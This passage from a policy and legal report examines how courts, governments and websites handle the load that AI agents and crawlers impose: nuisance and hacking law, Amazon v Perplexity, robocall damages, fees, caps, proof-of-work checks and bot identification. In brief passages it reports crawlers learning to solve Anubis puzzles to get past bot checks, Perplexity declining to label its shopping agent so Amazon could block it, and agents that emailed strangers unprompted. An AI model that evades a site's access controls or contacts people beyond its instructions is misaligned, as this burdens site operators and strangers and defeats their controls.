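The case still shows what a court may accept as proof. Phillips granted the ban largely on residents' experience, although Waymo maintained that nobody had shown a breach of the noise standards. Such proof matters for harms like intermittent beeping, which barely affects average noise levels. The ruling also suggests that a permit for round-the-clock operation may not protect a company from a nuisance claim, though the appeal could change that.

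We can learn much less from it about agents on the web. The lots have an address and one main operator, and the city was willing to spend months in court on its residents' behalf. Residents who had heard the same beeps could also support each other's accounts. A slow booking page isn't land, and its visitors don't know each other or whose agents slowed it.

A city might argue that everyone shares a right of access to its public services, and that jamming a booking page is therefore a public nuisance. Courts have disagreed about how far to extend public nuisance law. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer. The argument looks weaker for a private website, because the public usually has no right to use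 it.

### When a crawler trespasses

The nearest equivalent of nuisance for a website owner is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a computer. The owner of a computer generally has to show some harm to sue, whereas a landowner can sue a person who crosses a field without damaging it.

In *eBay v Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California accepted evidence of very little harm. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search several online auctions at once. Its software sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, around 1.5% of all the requests eBay received. eBay estimated the cost at between $45,000 and $62,000 over ten months and had no evidence of lost customers.

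The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, mainly because other companies might imitate it. It would take about 64 crawlers of the same size to equal all of eBay's other traffic. This reasoning resembles the argument about wheelbarrows, except that the other crawlers had not arrived yet. If courts generally reasoned this way, almost any website could keep out almost any agent, because any agent could have imitators.

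California's Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel objected that staff had wasted time reading the messages and trying to block them. If each recipient spent twenty seconds on an email, one mailing to 35,000 people would have taken about 194 hours of staff time.

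The court held, by four votes to three, that the lost time was not an injury to Intel's interest in its computers, which had worked normally. The majority compared the claim to treating a reader's distress at an unpleasant letter as damage to the letterbox. They did not reject the eBay decision, but read it as depending on a real threat to the computers' performance.

Under *Hamidi*, a California court would probably not count most of the harm to people who receive agents' messages. The iLands emails took up professors' time, and a false bug report takes up the time of curl's maintainers, but neither impairs their computers. A page that takes eight seconds to load instead of one is a stronger case, because the computer is visibly working less well. But the claim would belong to the town office, which owns or rents the server, not to the residents who waited.

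### Amazon v Perplexity

Website owners have also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. They can sue anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, so staff time can count here, though it did not help Intel's claim. Small sites could still fall short of $5,000. If agents cost the town office an extra $20 each Monday, its loss is $1,040 a year.

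Amazon used this law against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop using the assistant to make purchases on the site.

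The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. When a user asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed them.

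The judges also worried that if the assistant's visits counted as hacking, users could face criminal charges for shopping with it. A similar claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, even though that law is broader.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case continues in the lower court.

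The ruling is narrow. The judges said they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers trespass to chattels. The result could also differ for an agent that runs on a company's own servers and contacts websites directly, like the fetchers Chen and colleagues tested.

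Amazon can still set rules for its customers in its terms of service, and breaking such terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important ruling under the hacking law, but a judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. However, Amazon's agreement is mainly with its customers, so enforcing it would mean suing people who want to buy things or closing their accounts.

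In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG. He asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster to pursue the brokers instead. The answer matters a great deal for diffuse harms, because if a company that sells a million booking agents isn't liable, the injured party must pursue a million customers who each did almost nothing, rather than one defendant with money and lawyers.

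Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. Websites need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more than they need, and ordinary people can't check the terms of every site before they visit. Amazon's case illustrates this difficulty, since a shop has reasons to keep out a rival's assistant that are unrelated to the load on its servers.

### A price of $500 a call

For unwanted phone calls, Congress avoided most questions about harm by setting a minimum award. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person who gets an illegal robocall can claim $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A judge can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The Act prohibits most calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent.

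If a recipient's time is worth $15 an hour, a call that wastes twenty seconds costs them about 8 cents, so the $500 they can claim is 6,000 times the harm. That can make sense if hardly anybody sues. If one recipient in 6,000 claims the $500, the caller pays about 8 cents per call on average, which equals the harm. If one in ten claims it, the caller pays an average of $50 per call, and even a caller whose calls were mostly useful would have to stop.

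In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. The ruling followed calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The Supreme Court decided in 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v McKesson*, that trial judges need not follow the commission's interpretations of the Act. A judge could therefore rule that AI voices are not "artificial", though the word seems to cover them.

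The Act fits salespeople's robocalls better than calls from a personal AI assistant. Its limits on artificial voices cover mobile phones, home lines and emergency lines, but not most business landlines. They usually wouldn't apply to an agent that keeps a call centre busy, but they might apply to one that phones a plumber's mobile. The plumber has probably consented to ordinary enquiries by advertising the number, since the commission has long treated giving out a number as permission to call it. That consent does not extend to sales calls from an agent.

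It is also unclear who counts as the caller when an agent dials. In 2015 the commission considered two apps that sent text messages inviting people to join. It treated users of TextMe as the senders because they chose whom to invite, but treated the company behind Glide as the sender because the app messaged everyone in a user's contacts by default. By that reasoning, a person who tells an agent to ring a particular restaurant is the caller. If the agent decides on its own to contact strangers, as the agents on iLands did by email, the company that runs it is more likely to count as the caller.

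### Pooling small claims

A fixed award of $500 gives some people a reason to sue alone, but most won't. Lawsuits over small sums would be rare without class actions because, as the American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A class action lets one person sue for everybody with the same kind of claim, which spreads a lawyer's costs over thousands of people.

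Class actions also undermine the reason for setting high damages per call, which was that few people would claim. If a company makes 100,000 illegal calls of twenty seconds each, the lost time is worth about $8,300, but a class that includes every recipient can claim $50 million at $500 per call. In *Wakefield v ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 illegal calls, which came to more than $925 million at the same rate. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the award was so large that it violated the Constitution.

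Many companies settle because a trial could bankrupt them, and they pay far less than they could owe if they lost. In 2015 a judge approved a settlement of about $75 million over Capital One's automated calls to roughly 17 million people. Those who filed a claim got about $35 each. The settlement averaged a little over $4 for each person called, which is still much more than most of them could have lost from one short call.

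Some class action settlements allot more money to the lawyers than to the class members. In a case over glucosamine pills, a settlement would have paid class members about $865,000 and their lawyers almost $2 million, but an appeals court rejected it in 2014. Many class members never collect anything. In a 2019 Federal Trade Commission study of consumer settlements, the median share of notified people who filed a claim was 9%.

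The fixed price also attracts people who want to be called. Melody Stoops, a Pennsylvania woman, bought at least 35 mobile phones to receive robocalls and sue over them. She chose Florida area codes because she expected more debt collectors to call people there. A judge dismissed her case in 2016 because the calls had not harmed any interest of hers that the law protects. As with airport noise, the number of claims may then reflect the efforts of a few determined people more than the number of calls that bother the public.

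Bystanders, such as a resident who waited for a slow page, would have one advantage over an agent's customers in a class action, because they never agreed to the agent developer's terms of service. Companies often use such terms to require customers to settle disputes individually and out of court, and the US Supreme Court has generally upheld these clauses.

The main obstacle is that the 600 residents together lose only about $2,600 a year, too little to interest any lawyer. A law that awarded each of them $5 a week would raise the claim to $156,000, enough to attract a lawyer, but the agents' owners or developers would then pay 60 times the harm. They would probably stop sending agents to the page, including the one that got the Monday shift worker an appointment.

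The residents would also have to prove who had waited, but a web server's log wouldn't reliably identify them or the agents. By contrast, a robocaller's phone records list every number it dialled, so a court can identify the people it called and count the violations.

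## Charges, limits and identity checks

Website owners and public offices can reduce the load from agents without going to court. They can charge for requests, limit how many each person sends, or check who is sending them. All of these remedies burden honest users, and a badly chosen one moves the load elsewhere without reducing it.

### What governments have tried

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the 84 cases of agentic flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Most responses were narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. The more concrete ones fall into three overlapping groups:

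| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 21 | Detecting AI-generated medical certificates in Brazil |
| Added friction | 14 | Blocking IP addresses in Japan |
| Small redesigns | 13 | A service for checking case numbers in South Korea |

Schmitz and colleagues say these responses appear effective, but they didn't measure the results. One of their examples, Australia's reintroduction of fees for information requests, never happened.

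The Australian government introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have allowed such fees, partly because of a supposed wave of AI-generated requests. Johnson (2025) reported in *No bots about it* that officials then admitted to senators that they couldn't identify requests from bots or say whether there were any. The fees would not have applied to requests for personal information, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests.

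Australia's Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025 passed the lower house in November, but the government withdrew it in the Senate on 5 March 2026 after the opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups objected (InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026)). Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) now lists it as "Not Proceeding". The head of Transparency International Australia welcomed the decision but said the FOI system still suffers from delays and a lack of resources, according to LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*.

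In Japan, officials blocked some IP addresses from commenting on a national energy plan. The economy ministry had found that 46 people sent 3,940 comments, about 10% of the total, and believed they had used AI, according to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), which summarises a newspaper report. Limiting each of the 46 to one comment would still have left ministry staff with about 90% of the comments to read. Blocking an address can shut out other people who share the connection. There appears to be no public record of whether the blocks are still in place.

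### Fees, deposits and the people they deter

Fees reduce demand. In 2013, Britain began charging people up to £1,200 to bring an employment claim, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights. The reductions for people on low incomes had evidently not been enough to prevent this.

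A flat fee is harder on a poor applicant than on a bulk sender. Suppose an office charges $20 per request, and a typical claim is worth $200 and has a 30% chance of success. A claims firm that files 1,000 such claims pays $20,000 and wins about $60,000 for itself and its clients, with little risk of losing money. An applicant with one such claim has a 70% chance of losing $20 that she may need for food, and she has to pay before she knows the result.

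The table compares several ways to change this, using the example of two residents who each send a two-page request and a firm that sends 1,000 fifty-page requests, of which 300 succeed.

| Charge | Resident whose request succeeds | Resident whose request fails | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per request | $20 | $20 | $20,000 |
| $20 deposit, returned on success | $0 | $20 | $14,000 |
| Two free requests a year, then $20 each | $0 | $0 | $19,960 |
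| Ten free pages per request, then $1 a page | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

A refundable deposit charges people according to how often they are wrong. At a 5% success rate, a $20 deposit costs an average of $19 per request, and at 90% it costs $2. But applicants must still pay $20 up front, and somebody has to decide which requests deserve a refund. If curl had taken a deposit for each of the 45 findings it got from OSS-Scanner and returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, it would have kept the money for 36 ordinary bugs that were worth reporting. Daniel Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 but thought it would be hostile for an open project, and curl had no system for handling the money.

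A free allowance protects people who rarely send anything, but a claims firm can get around it by filing in its clients' names. The Netherlands addressed this more directly. Schmitz and colleagues report that a reform there stopped firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request about property valuations. The reform removes the firms' reason to file these requests in bulk, and it does so without charging homeowners.

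A charge per page comes closest to making senders pay for the load they add, though pages are only a rough measure of reading time. Some services can't use any of these charges, because many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

### Why a cap can make submissions longer

A cap on submissions per person applies regardless of wealth, and most people would never reach it. It requires an identity check, because otherwise a sender could get around the cap by opening more accounts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that in 2026 the preprint archive arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month.

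Naito's paper explains how such a cap can fail. Reviewers can keep up only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one takes to review and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose an office with 100 hours of reviewing time gets 100 submissions that take an hour each. It introduces a cap, and the number falls to 60. People who can no longer send a second submission put everything into the first, and each now takes two hours. The office needs 120 hours, so it is worse off than before the cap.

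Patent applicants behaved somewhat like this long before chatbots. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced a new scale of fees for extra claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects). Applicants then filed fewer claims but sought protection as broad as before. Descriptions of inventions have been getting longer for two decades at patent offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length. Rewriting a document to fit such rules used to take a lawyer's time, but a language model can now do it in seconds.

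Limiting length instead creates the opposite problem. Japan's public comment website accepts up to 6,000 characters per comment, but the documents under discussion can run to hundreds of pages, so a detailed response may have to be split into several comments, as CNIC's *Government’s alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) points out. CNIC campaigns against nuclear power and has an interest in keeping comments on energy policy unrestricted. Still, if the site also limited each person to one comment, nobody could submit a response longer than 6,000 characters.

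Naito suggests scoring submissions on several features that software can count, such as claims, pages and references. Naito would divide each count by its median from before AI tools became common, raise any result below one to one, and multiply the results. An application with twice the median for all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Submissions that score above a threshold would carry an extra cost.

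Naito argues that the charge should be in time, because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day. In the paper's test case, the applicant waits at an office that checks identity documents. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold means sixteen hours. But a company could still buy access by hiring somebody to wait at $30 an hour, or $480 in total. Waiting would also be hardest on disabled people and those who live far from an office. Naito doesn't recommend this scheme and offers it only to show that a charge in time is possible.

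In Naito's simulations, a cap combined with a score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training reviewers alone. Most of the advantage disappeared if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years. Nobody has tried the scheme, so these results depend on assumed growth rates. When Naito assumed that submissions would not take longer to review, the cap alone prevented overload for all thirty simulated years. An office should therefore check whether its submissions are getting longer before it adopts anything more complicated than a cap.

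### Making computers do a sum first

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a computer solve a small puzzle before sending each email, an approach now called proof-of-work. If a puzzle takes five seconds, an ordinary sender hardly notices, but a spammer who wants to send a million messages needs about 58 days of computing on one machine.

Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, applies the idea to websites. Iaso wrote it after Amazon's crawler overloaded a personal server. The website sends each new visitor's browser a random string of characters. The browser tries one number after another until the string and the number together produce a code that starts with enough zeros. If each character of the code has sixteen possible values, finding one that starts with four zeros takes an average of 16⁴ = 65,536 tries. The website can check the answer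 with a single calculation.

Anubis stopped a lot of traffic at first. The GNOME project, which makes desktop software for Linux, reported in March 2025 that over two and a half hours, only about 3% of 81,000 requests had passed the check. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or had scripts turned off, but most probably came from bots.

The puzzle itself may have had little to do with this success. Many crawlers apparently failed only because they didn't run the script. In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a free cloud server would need only about six minutes to solve enough puzzles to enter every known site with Anubis. That same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. By default, a browser that has solved one can keep opening pages for up to a week, so a crawler that opens thousands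 needs very little computation per page.

A harder puzzle would not help much, because the people with the slowest computers would suffer most. Naito makes a similar point about email, where an amount of computation that legitimate senders can manage is negligible for an attacker with far more computing power.

### Payment for pages

Sites can also charge crawlers and agents money. Cloudflare has been testing a system for this, Pay Per Crawl, since July 2025. When an identified crawler requests a page, the site can let it in, block it or reply with a price and "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone unused. The crawler's operator pays through Cloudflare.

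The system was still in private testing a year later, when Cloudflare said it was beginning to turn it into Pay Per Use, under which publishers earn money when their content appears in an answer (Chowdhury). That may reflect the content's value better, but it is a worse measure of server load, because an assistant that opens thirty pages and uses one would pay for one even though websites had to send all thirty.

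Chowdhury's proposal, terms.txt, would let a site charge without going through a company like Cloudflare. The site publishes a file that sets out who may use which pages, for what purpose and at what price. One sample file sets a price of $0.002 per request for training data and gives search engines free access. Software on the site's server checks each request and either refuses it or sends the page with a signed receipt. In Chowdhury's tests, each check took 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds, or between three and eleven minutes of processor time per million requests.

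At the sample price, the 150,000 page hits that slowed the Community Science Institute's site would have cost crawlers $300, while sending the pages cost an estimated $2.40. The institute probably wouldn't have received that money, because terms.txt can't force crawlers to identify themselves. A site can require signed requests for certain pages, but that also blocks ordinary visitors, whose browsers don't sign requests. Terms.txt gives honest operators a reason to identify themselves, since only signed requests can get paid pages or use a customer's subscription, but Chowdhury doesn't claim that it stops anonymous scraping.

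Bandara and colleagues object to charging for every request. They argue that an agent should owe what the person it represents would owe, so it should pay nothing to read a free article. But a person who reads a free article often sees advertisements, and an agent doesn't.

### Who is asking?

All these charges and caps work better if a site can recognise the sender. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent's operator sign each request with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key on the operator's site, so another company can't pretend to be OpenAI, for example. The IETF, which sets internet standards, formally took up the proposal on 1 September 2026.

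A signature shows who sent a request but not whether the stated purpose is true. If an operator claims to be building a search index but never sends any visitors, a site can use the signed requests as evidence and withdraw the operator's access. Small developers may find it harder to earn a site's trust. The standard also covers only agents whose operators choose to sign. An agent that works through its user's browser, like Perplexity's shopping assistant, can look like any other visitor.

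To limit how much each person sends, a site needs to know which requests come from the same individual, and recognising an agent's operator isn't enough to establish that. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed public services to digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have. These systems can also fill in forms with details the government already holds, which saves honest applicants time.

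Identity checks make anonymity harder. CNIC gives the example of a government employee who opposes a policy and would not dare comment under her own name. The terms.txt design partly addresses this by having an identity provider give each user a different pseudonym for each website. A comment site could then count the comments sent under each pseudonym without learning whose it was. The employee would still have to trust the identity provider, which might be the government she works for.

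Software maintainers often care less about a contributor's legal name than about whether someone trusted will vouch for that person. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the program Ghostty, released a tool to manage this vouching in February 2026. Each project keeps a public list of trusted contributors, and the tool can close pull requests from anyone who isn't on it. Newcomers introduce themselves and ask someone with the authority to vouch for them. Projects can also share their lists.

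Vouching shifts some of the work from reviewing code to judging people, and there seem to be no published figures on how much time it saves. It mainly disadvantages newcomers. Five of curl's fourteen most active contributors in 2026 were new that year, and curl might have lost some of them if it had turned away strangers. Vouching also does little to limit the number of submissions. ArXiv has long required many new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, yet it still needed a monthly cap.

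### Taxes on AI use

A tax could reach agents that websites can't identify, because the government would collect it from the companies that run the models. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for regulators. They mention that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

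For small, widespread harms, the difficulty is choosing what to tax. Other economists have considered a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, each about three quarters of a word. A 200-page complaint contains about 133,000 tokens, so at $1 per million tokens its author would pay 13 cents. An official who earns $25 an hour and reads twenty pages an hour would take ten hours to read it, at a cost of $250. A programmer who used ten million tokens on a private project would pay $10 but take up nobody else's time. The tax would barely affect the complaint and would fall mostly on people who impose no burden on anyone.

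Faivre and Cen accept that a tax has to match the harm. In their example, taxing the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while taxing the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. They also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that AI is hard to separate from other computing.

A broad tax makes more sense as a way to raise money. Sending each resident 8 cents for a slow web page would be impractical, but a government could spend the revenue on staff and better systems for the services that agents use most. The tax would not give anyone a reason to send fewer requests, so those services would still need their own limits or charges.

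### Charging or adding capacity

Deterring requests is only worthwhile if it costs less than handling them. Suppose an office now gets 3,000 requests a month, 1,000 more than before people had agents. Each takes half an hour of staff time, worth $12.50, so handling the extra requests costs $12,500 a month. A $10 fee would deter 900 requests and save $11,250 in staff time, but collecting the fee on the remaining 2,100 would cost $2 each, or $4,200.

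The result depends on which requests disappear. The fee payments themselves only transfer money to the office. If a worthwhile request brings a benefit of $40 and the others bring none, the fee has these effects:

| Worthwhile requests deterred | Staff time saved | Cost of collection | Benefits lost | Net effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $11,250 | $4,200 | $2,000 | +$5,050 |
| 300 | $11,250 | $4,200 | $12,000 | −$4,950 |

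The break-even point is about 176. An office should therefore hire people if its extra requests are mostly valid, and consider a charge if they are mostly junk. The employment tribunals show how hard it is to predict which requests a fee will deter.

AI can make extra capacity cheaper. Suppose software for sorting requests costs $20,000 a year, plus $1 per request to run it and check its work, and saves ten minutes of staff time per request. It would pay for itself above about 6,300 requests a year. The office in the example, which gets 36,000 a year, would save about $94,000, while an office with 2,000 would lose money unless it shared the system with others.

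In a 2025 trial, a Japanese government agency used a language model to summarise public comments and sort them by whether they supported a proposal. Fujitsu (2026) reports that officials confirmed the model was effective, but Fujitsu made the model and plans to sell the service. Simpler software that groups identical comments might sometimes be enough. According to a newspaper headline cited by CNIC, 96% of 207,000 comments on reusing soil from decontamination work had matching wording. Grouping these would have left about 8,300 other comments to read, plus one copy of each repeated text.

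Staff can't hand over everything to software. Many laws restrict automated decisions, and an official who has to check every summary against the original saves little time. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, also warns of bias and dependence on one supplier. TNO prefers to redesign services, in some cases by paying benefits automatically so that nobody has to apply. This would eliminate the requests without excluding anyone, but Schmitz and colleagues note that such reforms can take years, whereas an office with a payment system can introduce a fee almost at once.

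Naito's main argument against relying on capacity is that demand may keep compounding. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). A cap can slow the growth itself. But demand could instead jump once and level off when most people have the tools. Naito cites evidence that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, and accepts that this was a one-time increase. If public services see the same pattern, they could hire enough staff once and avoid permanent restrictions. Agents that file requests without being asked might cause another jump later.

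### Who should have to do what

Some of the load comes from decisions that only an agent's provider can change. When xAI's service sends six requests to answer one question, the user doesn't know and can't stop it. It makes sense for the provider to pay for those requests, and to be required to sign them, wait when a server signals it to, and reuse recent copies of pages. A provider that passes the charges on to its customers still has a reason to reduce them. When agents choose on their own which strangers to contact, as the iLands agents did, the provider should also have to limit the total number of messages its agents send each recipient.

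Caps and page charges should apply to the user, who decides whether to send a fifty-page complaint or apply for a thousand jobs. If they applied to the provider, a few careless customers could use up the limit for a million careful ones. Users should also be responsible for what their agents submit, including any invented court rulings.

Receiving services should also publish limits that software can read, and keep free access open to people who can't pay or don't have a digital identity. They should remove avoidable reasons to send requests in bulk. The town office could do this by drawing lots for its appointments, as suggested earlier. Agents might then enter the same person hundreds of times, but the office could discard duplicate names and addresses before the draw, and would need to check identity documents only for the sixty winners.
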